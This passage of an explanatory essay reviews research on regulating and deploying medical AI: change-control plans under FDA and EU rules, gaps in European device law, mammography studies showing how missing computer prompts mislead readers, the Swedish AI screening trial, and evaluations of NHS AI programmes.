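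Under a regime that relies on approval before sale, the manufacturer must first decide whether the update is a "significant" change. Li and colleagues say that EU rules leave this unclear, so the manufacturer may need repeated discussions with its notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. Suppose the assessors notice the loss at the old-camera clinics, the manufacturer produces version 3, and the whole process takes nine months. Clinics keep using version 1 in the meantime. If they see 500 patients with the disease each month, they see 4,500 in that time, and version 1 misses about 90 cases that version 3 would have found.

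Now suppose the regulator has already approved a change plan that allows retraining for new cameras, provided the program still finds at least 88% of cases for every type of camera. Version 2 fails this test, so the manufacturer may not release it. Version 3 passes, and clinics have it within weeks. The manufacturer records the change for users and monitors the results. If it later wanted the program to predict strokes, it would need new approval, because the plan doesn't cover that purpose.

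The plan works here because someone thought to set a separate limit for each type of camera. With a single limit of 88% for all patients, version 2 would have passed, and no outside assessor would have looked at it before release. A change plan therefore moves the hardest judgement earlier, when the manufacturer and regulator know less about what may go wrong, so monitoring after release is as important as the plan. Li and colleagues thought the FDA had given too little guidance on monitoring and incident reports, and advised the UK to follow the EU on both.

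They also suggest that regulators vary the requirements according to how fast the data, technology and medical practice change, and how serious an error would be. Anticipated changes could go through a lighter procedure than unanticipated ones. That seems sensible, although the loss at the clinics with old cameras was an unanticipated effect of an anticipated change.

### Gaps in European device law

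Li and colleagues find that the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 makes one party, the "manufacturer", mainly responsible for compliance. Yet many people influence how an AI device performs. In the retina example, these include the people who supplied the training images, the managers who kept the old cameras, and the clinicians who act on the program's output. If a patient loses her sight, each of them can blame someone else, which Li and colleagues call the "many hands" problem.

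Workshop participants discussed making a development team responsible as a group, having systems keep records that let an investigator trace who did what, and having a third party check a product as it passes from its developer to a hospital. The EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal when the paper appeared, separates the duties of an AI system's provider from those of the organisation that uses it. But holding a single manufacturer responsible has the advantage that an injured patient knows whom to sue. Dividing responsibility more fairly could leave her with several parties to sue and less chance of winning. Insurance and compensation funds, which Li and colleagues also recommend, would help her without settling who was at fault.

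Another gap concerns harms that appear only across a population. The regulation classifies devices mainly by the physical harm they could do to an individual. But an AI device can also perform slightly worse for one group of people, often because its training data did not represent them well. Li and colleagues mention a melanoma detection tool, trained on white patients, that did not work on black skin.

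Smaller differences are much harder to see. If an old-camera clinic has 50 patients with the disease each year, version 1 would miss about five and version 2 about eight. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so the clinic would have no reason to suspect the software. Across 100 such clinics, version 1 would miss about 500 patients a year and version 2 about 800, and the cause would be fairly obvious to anyone who had those totals.

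Someone therefore has to combine the clinics' results, and the arrangements for doing so were poor. Li and colleagues report that the public could not use the EU's database for market surveillance, and that complicated procedures led to serious under-reporting of incidents. They criticised the British government for declining to require manufacturers to provide a direct link for reporting incidents. Such a link would help with obvious failures but would not reveal the retina program's extra misses, because no clinician would know there was anything to report.

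The paper also returns to the question from 2003. The device regulation requires a device to be safe and perform as intended, but doesn't require it to provide explanations. Li and colleagues note that a model people can interpret in one setting may not be interpretable in another. If so, a manufacturer can't test an explanation once in the laboratory and assume it will work on every ward.

### Who regulates the regulator?

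Rules can also fail in practice. The EU's device regulation set stricter requirements before there were enough notified bodies to apply them and before the necessary computer systems were ready. Gilbert and colleagues say that products became unavailable and that some firms began to seek American approval first, though they call the evidence for that shift anecdotal. They see the episode as part of a cycle in which weak rules lead to scandals, scandals lead to strict rules, and strict rules keep useful products off the market until the public demands looser ones.

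They propose that legislators treat a regulation much as regulators treat a device:

- Before adopting it, they should define its purpose and assess the risks of introducing it.
- An independent body should check it against performance requirements.
- Someone should monitor how it works in practice, almost in real time.
- When something goes wrong, there should be an investigation of the root cause and a correction.

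Monitoring would have revealed the shortage of notified bodies early, since waiting times are easy to measure. A prior risk assessment might have missed it, because the shortage depended on how many organisations would choose to go through a demanding approval process. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

They also admit that there may be "no perfect answer" to who should regulate the regulator. An independent board would add complexity, and its members would be hard to choose. Performance requirements would also be hard to set in advance for a regulation whose success depends on politics and the economy. These objections to the independent check are serious, but they are weaker against monitoring and investigation, which existing institutions could begin without a new board.

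### The rules since 2023

Change plans have spread, as both papers predicted. The FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted the same year, a system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for changes its provider specified in the original one.

Gilbert and colleagues had argued against filling the gaps in device law with new legislation, and preferred flexible guidance under the existing regulation. The EU did not take that advice, but the group's concern about two overlapping laws was reasonable. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for medical devices and reducing the overlap.

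They expected a new UK device regulation in 2023, but it did not arrive that year. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025, before the wider reform of approvals was complete. The British regulator also opened a sandbox for medical AI in 2024, where developers and regulators try out new approaches together, as both papers had recommended.

Anderson appears to have made no public statement about general-purpose or frontier AI.

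## What happens to dependability when AI tools enter hospitals?

DIRC's study of computer-aided mammography gives real figures for the problem in the invented weld example. Anderson did not co-write the study, though three of its seven authors worked in informatics at Edinburgh. They and their City University colleagues studied R2 ImageChecker, a program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram so that the person reading it will look there. The researchers call these marks prompts.

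*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) started from a trial that other researchers had run. Fifty experienced readers had looked at 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the tool's prompts and once without, and decided each time whether to recall the woman for more tests. On average, the tool made no significant difference to how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled.

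Readers may have ignored the tool because it produced too many false alarms. To check this, Alberdi and colleagues divided the cancers by whether the tool had marked the right place.

| The tool's output | Cancers missed without the tool | Cancers missed with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Did not mark the cancer | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| All cancers | 24.7% | 24.2% |

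The readers and the tool tended to miss the same cancers, so the pair had little diversity. Even without prompts, readers missed over half of the cancers that the tool would miss. Alberdi and colleagues suggested tuning such a tool to the cases that readers tend to get wrong, which might help more than raising its overall accuracy.

Readers working without the tool made 741 wrong decisions about cancers, and in 314 of these the tool had marked the right spot. Their miss rate barely changed when they used the tool, but it would have fallen to 14.3% if they had acted on every correct prompt and otherwise decided as before.

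The prompts still affected the readers' decisions. When readers changed their minds about a cancer that the tool had marked, the change was for the better 147 times and for the worse 113 times. For cancers that the tool had failed to mark, 73 changes were for the better and 89 for the worse. People change their minds between two readings anyway, so neither pair of numbers means much alone, but the difference between the two pairs is statistically significant. In this trial, the tool's help with some cancers and the harm it did with others roughly cancelled out.

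### Cancers without a prompt

The trial included few cancers that the tool had missed, so the City researchers put together a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed. Twenty readers from the trial went through the set with the tool's prompts and recalled only 52% of the cancers. This was so low that the researchers suspected the cases themselves, so they asked 19 other readers to go through the same set without the tool. They then removed six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram.

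Readers with the tool recalled 61% of the remaining 24 cancers, compared with 73% for readers without it. The gap was widest for cancers where the tool had placed no prompt. Readers with the tool missed 67% of those, and readers without it missed 46%. Where the tool had marked only the wrong places, readers with it missed 45% and readers without it missed 33%.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, explain that they could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they thought of the second group only after seeing the first one's results. The group with the tool included twelve radiologists and the other only six. If radiologists read better than the other staff, that imbalance should have favoured the tool, so it is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers chose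 cases to make the tool fail, and it missed two thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about a third in the trial, so the gap of 12 percentage points is not an estimate of the harm in a clinic.

Researchers watched readers at work, in the trial and in ordinary screening, for about a month in all, which helped to explain what had gone wrong. Readers were told to use a prompt only as a reason to look at something, but some treated it as a second opinion, and one said of a doubtful case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". They also took the absence of prompts as a sign that a woman was healthy, which was fairly sensible because most mammograms had prompts and one without any was usually normal. In the original trial, this habit seems to have spared some healthy women a recall. When the tool correctly placed no prompt, readers recalled 9.7% of healthy women, compared with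 15.5% without the tool.

Alberdi and colleagues found no evidence that readers had looked less carefully, as in the weld example, though they could not rule it out. They thought it more plausible that readers had noticed something ambiguous and dismissed it because the tool had not prompted them. If so, telling readers to look harder would help little. They suggested occasionally including made-up cases with wrong prompts, to remind readers what the tool gets wrong, or giving readers a procedure for weighing the absence of a prompt.

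The trial was also artificial because it contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does and its readers worked alone. In the NHS, two people commonly read each mammogram and often discuss the difficult ones. But later experiments have found the same effect. *The message matters* (2024) cites several in which people missed more cancers with a wrong prompt than with no tool at all.

### The Swedish trial

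Both the software and the way clinics use it have changed a great deal since then. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the system sent each mammogram to either one or two radiologists and helped them find cancers. About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single radiologist, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025).

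Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were not recalled. With AI, the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure.

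It is worth asking where the extra seven percentage points came from. The trial counts a screening programme's sensitivity as

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that the trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, AI-supported screening found roughly 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced in that time. Some would have become dangerous later, and some might never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues found the improvement in invasive cancers but not in those still confined to where they began. This is reassuring because confined cancers are more likely to be harmless.

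The Swedish trial tested the software together with the rule that allocates radiologists and the radiologists' reactions to the AI. A test of the software alone involves running it on mammograms with known outcomes and counting how many cancers it marks. R2 ImageChecker did well by that standard, with a reported sensitivity of up to 90%, but made no difference to its users' average results. The combination tested in Sweden can work well even if the AI sometimes misleads a reader, as long as the time it saves, or the second reader on the riskier cases, makes up for this.

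But a hospital cannot tell from the trial which part of the arrangement produced the benefit, or whether a different arrangement would work as well. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares the trial with two other prospective studies. In one, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and detection was about 4% higher, though the difference could be due to chance. In the other, from Korea, AI assisted a single reader, and detection rose by 13.8%. The review calculates an average for all three studies but advises against using it because the studies "asked different questions".

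An average improvement can also hide harm to some patients, as it did in the older trial. Four of the 2005 authors returned to this in a handbook chapter, *Computer Aided Detection*, in which Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues argue that anyone planning to use such a tool has to weigh benefits to some patients against harm to others. In Sweden the improvement was consistent across ages and breast densities, so at least none of those groups seems to have been made worse off.

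### Learning when to rely on a tool

Most hospitals that buy an AI tool have no trial of the tool as they plan to use it, and have to find out for themselves what it is good for. Anderson co-wrote a 2024 study of how this happens in medical diagnosis. In two of its four cases, developers were still trying to show that AI could be useful in practice. In the other two, hospitals were extending more established tools to new places.

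The researchers describe the process as social learning, in which developers, users and regulators work out through use what a technology is good for and how to control it. Nobody coordinated this process. In the early cases, people experimented to establish that a tool had clinical potential. In the later cases, they tried to verify that the tool was dependable in real clinics while also using it more widely and for more purposes. The researchers call the result domestication, the gradual fitting of a technology into a place's routines, which changes both the technology and the routines.

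Their main finding is that clinicians judged a tool's performance critically and relied on it only where its results could be shown to deserve trust, rather than trusting or distrusting it as a whole. The researchers regard this as responsible use in practice, even though no rule required it. It is close to Anderson's old ideal of systems that justify trust with evidence, except that here the clinicians produce the evidence as they use the tool.

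Four cases cannot show how common such good judgement is. The readers in the mammography study also believed they had learned what their tool would and would not mark, yet its omissions still misled them. Clinicians may find it much easier to learn about false alarms than about misses. A radiologist who looks at a marked shadow can often see at once that it is harmless, but if the tool and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the radiologist may not find out for a year or two, if ever. Selective reliance is therefore safest where someone follows up the patients and reports back.

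The 2024 study also found hospitals moving from separate products to platforms that offer a suite of AI tools. A platform makes each tool cheaper to buy, install and evaluate, and those costs had made many stand-alone products unviable. But a hospital that checks one tool carefully may be tempted to trust the platform's other tools without checking them. In *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson examine how hospitals themselves govern such tools, which they say few researchers have studied.

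Because tools and routines both change, the 2024 study argues for following a tool for years and at several sites, an approach it calls biographical. A short study might observe one hospital while staff are still enthusiastic about a new tool and another after a bad month. The case for this approach is stronger when makers update their products after approval. However, by the time a long study ends, the hospital may be using a different product.

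### The NHS AI Lab

Anderson next worked on the evaluation of the NHS AI Lab, a national programme set up in 2019 to speed up the safe use of AI in health and social care in England. The government announced £250 million for it. *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England* (Cresswell and Williams, 2026) puts its actual funding at £143.5 million. The University of Edinburgh's Usher Institute, which led the evaluation, puts it at £170 million in *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab*.

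Kathrin Cresswell ran the project. The Usher Institute's *Independent mixed-methods evaluation of the NHS AI Lab* records that Anderson had a supporting role in two parts of the project, one on how the Lab had worked and the other on the overall lessons. The team read 1,021 documents, carried out 85 interviews and observed 12 meetings and workshops, according to *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab* by Arden & GEM, the NHS organisation that supplied the health economists.

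The most striking benefit came from a diagnostic tool that helped staff across one region make urgent treatment decisions. The evaluators estimated that it saved over £44 million for a population of 150,000 patients, according to Computer Weekly's *Edinburgh University evaluation of NHS AI Lab finds early promise*. That is nearly £300 a patient, and almost a third of the lower funding figure for the whole Lab. But this is only one project, and the evaluators warned that some results were not yet available.

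Other parts of the programme went less well. Hospitals were often unsure how to buy AI products or fit them into their existing systems. Many projects dealt with popular subjects such as diagnosis and neglected less glamorous needs such as planning staff and bed use. Conflicting goals among the organisations in charge, the pandemic and changes of leadership all slowed progress. Digital Health's *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025) reports that the evaluators saw a risk that providers would not adopt tools that did not match their needs. The evaluators also recommended long-term, mixed-methods studies. This agrees with the 2024 paper, but Anderson worked on both, so it is hardly independent support.

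The evaluation's greatest weakness is that it was largely retrospective. Cresswell and Williams report that good baseline data were lacking, so it was difficult to tell what the Lab had changed. One policymaker told the team that people wanted to measure something and "don't really care what it is". A late evaluation also has little chance to improve the programme while it runs.

Some projects had better evidence. The Lab's award scheme gave more than £100 million to AI products, and independent teams evaluated the 13 furthest advanced. NHS England reports in a later review that only two of these evaluations were designed as randomised trials, while the rest compared outcomes before and after a hospital adopted the tool. Some teams measured a different accuracy from the one the supplier had reported.

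A before-and-after comparison is easy to misread. One product analysed brain scans to help doctors decide how to treat strokes, but it also let radiologists see the scans remotely. If patients did better afterwards, the reason might have been the AI or the faster access to images. The evaluators used interviews and other qualitative methods to separate the two. NHS England recommends such mixed designs because they can accommodate software updates and differences between hospitals. That is a fair point, but a trial can also randomise whole hospitals, as both of the randomised designs did. When randomising is impossible, a matched hospital without the tool is a useful check.

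In *A system-level analysis of challenges and strategies for scaling artificial intelligence* (2026), Mozaffar, Williams and two colleagues, including Anderson, returned to the Lab to ask why so few pilots lead to routine use. They studied ten of the 86 projects in the award scheme and identified 15 obstacles, which they traced to four causes: no clear route from a pilot to a purchase, divided authority, hospitals that lack the capacity to reorganise their work, and weak commercial incentives.

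These causes reinforce one another in a cycle that a better algorithm would not break. Suppose a hospital uses award money to try a tool and likes it. When the award ends, nobody has a budget to buy the tool, and the hospital next door insists on its own approval process. The supplier cannot predict its sales, so it puts less into support, which gives the next hospital a good reason to refuse the tool.

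The explanation is convincing within limits. It rests on the same interviews, documents and meetings as the main evaluation, and all ten projects had reached at least their first real use with patients. Mozaffar and colleagues acknowledge that projects that failed earlier may therefore be underrepresented, and they interviewed more widely to make up for it.

### Chest scans in 66 NHS trusts

The best independent check is *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025), by Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, a team led by University College London. They studied a £21 million programme to bring AI into 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England. The trusts belonged to 12 regional networks, ten of which took part. The team interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents.

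The programme expected the first tools to be in use in December 2023. By November 2024 they were running in 24 of the 66 trusts, and by June 2025 in 43. Networks chose the tools, but each trust had its own computer systems, safety forms and committees, so staff often had to repeat the same work trust by trust. Work went faster where there was a dedicated project manager. The two networks that stayed out of the study had joined late or were in serious difficulty, so the rollout may have gone somewhat worse than the study found.

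Radiologists and radiographers had to finish their own assessment before looking at the AI's, and their judgement took precedence. In principle this keeps the two opinions independent, but the mammography trial had given its readers much the same instruction, and prompts still influenced their decisions. Most of the chest tools also sorted scans by urgency, which affects a patient before anyone has looked at the scan. Senior clinicians asked who would be accountable if both they and the AI missed something, and the training did not cover this.

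Because of the delays, Ramsay and colleagues could not study daily use or the effects on patients. Their findings cover how AI is introduced into hospitals, but not whether it makes diagnosis more dependable. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* sets out a second phase, designed to cover use, costs and the experience of patients and staff.

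### Are AI tools different from earlier hospital computing?

Cresswell and Williams, writing without Anderson, compared the AI Lab with two earlier NHS programmes that their group had also evaluated. The National Programme for IT spent £12.7 billion, largely on trying to give every hospital an electronic record system. The Global Digital Exemplar programme spent £302 million on helping advanced hospitals go further and pass on what they learned. The evidence covers 15 years and includes over 1,000 interviews.

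In each programme, ministers promised quick results, responsibilities shifted, and new software had to work with old systems that nobody had budgeted to replace. Evaluators of successive programmes drew similar lessons, but the next programme seldom applied them. The exemplar programme was better at applying lessons than the others. One clinician said that after a two-hour session with the right people, their hospital developed in one year what had taken a partner hospital five.

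Ramsay and colleagues, using different data, also found that buying and installing AI takes more time and local work than planners expect, and that poor data and incompatible systems cause much of the delay. This agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among the Edinburgh papers, which share authors and some interviews. Neither Ramsay and colleagues nor the Edinburgh researchers can say how many patients were better or worse off with the AI.

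Cresswell and Williams found that many AI Lab tools produced results sooner than record systems, because they automated a single task and did not require a whole hospital to reorganise. This finding fits poorly with their proposal to invest first in basic infrastructure, then in shared learning and only then in innovation, since a hospital with mediocre records might reasonably buy a good stroke tool before improving them.

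Breast screening is the strongest counterexample, because large programmes have evidently used AI and got better results. Besides the Swedish trial, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a study of 463,094 women in Germany's national programme. Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall a larger share of women.

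Screening is an unusually favourable case, though. The task is nearly the same at every site, and Cresswell and Williams think large programmes do best with simple, standardised applications. Screening programmes also invite the same women back every few years and can count the cancers that appear in between, so they eventually learn what they missed. A hospital that uses AI on chest scans may never find out what it missed unless someone arranges to trace the patients whose scans were passed as clear.
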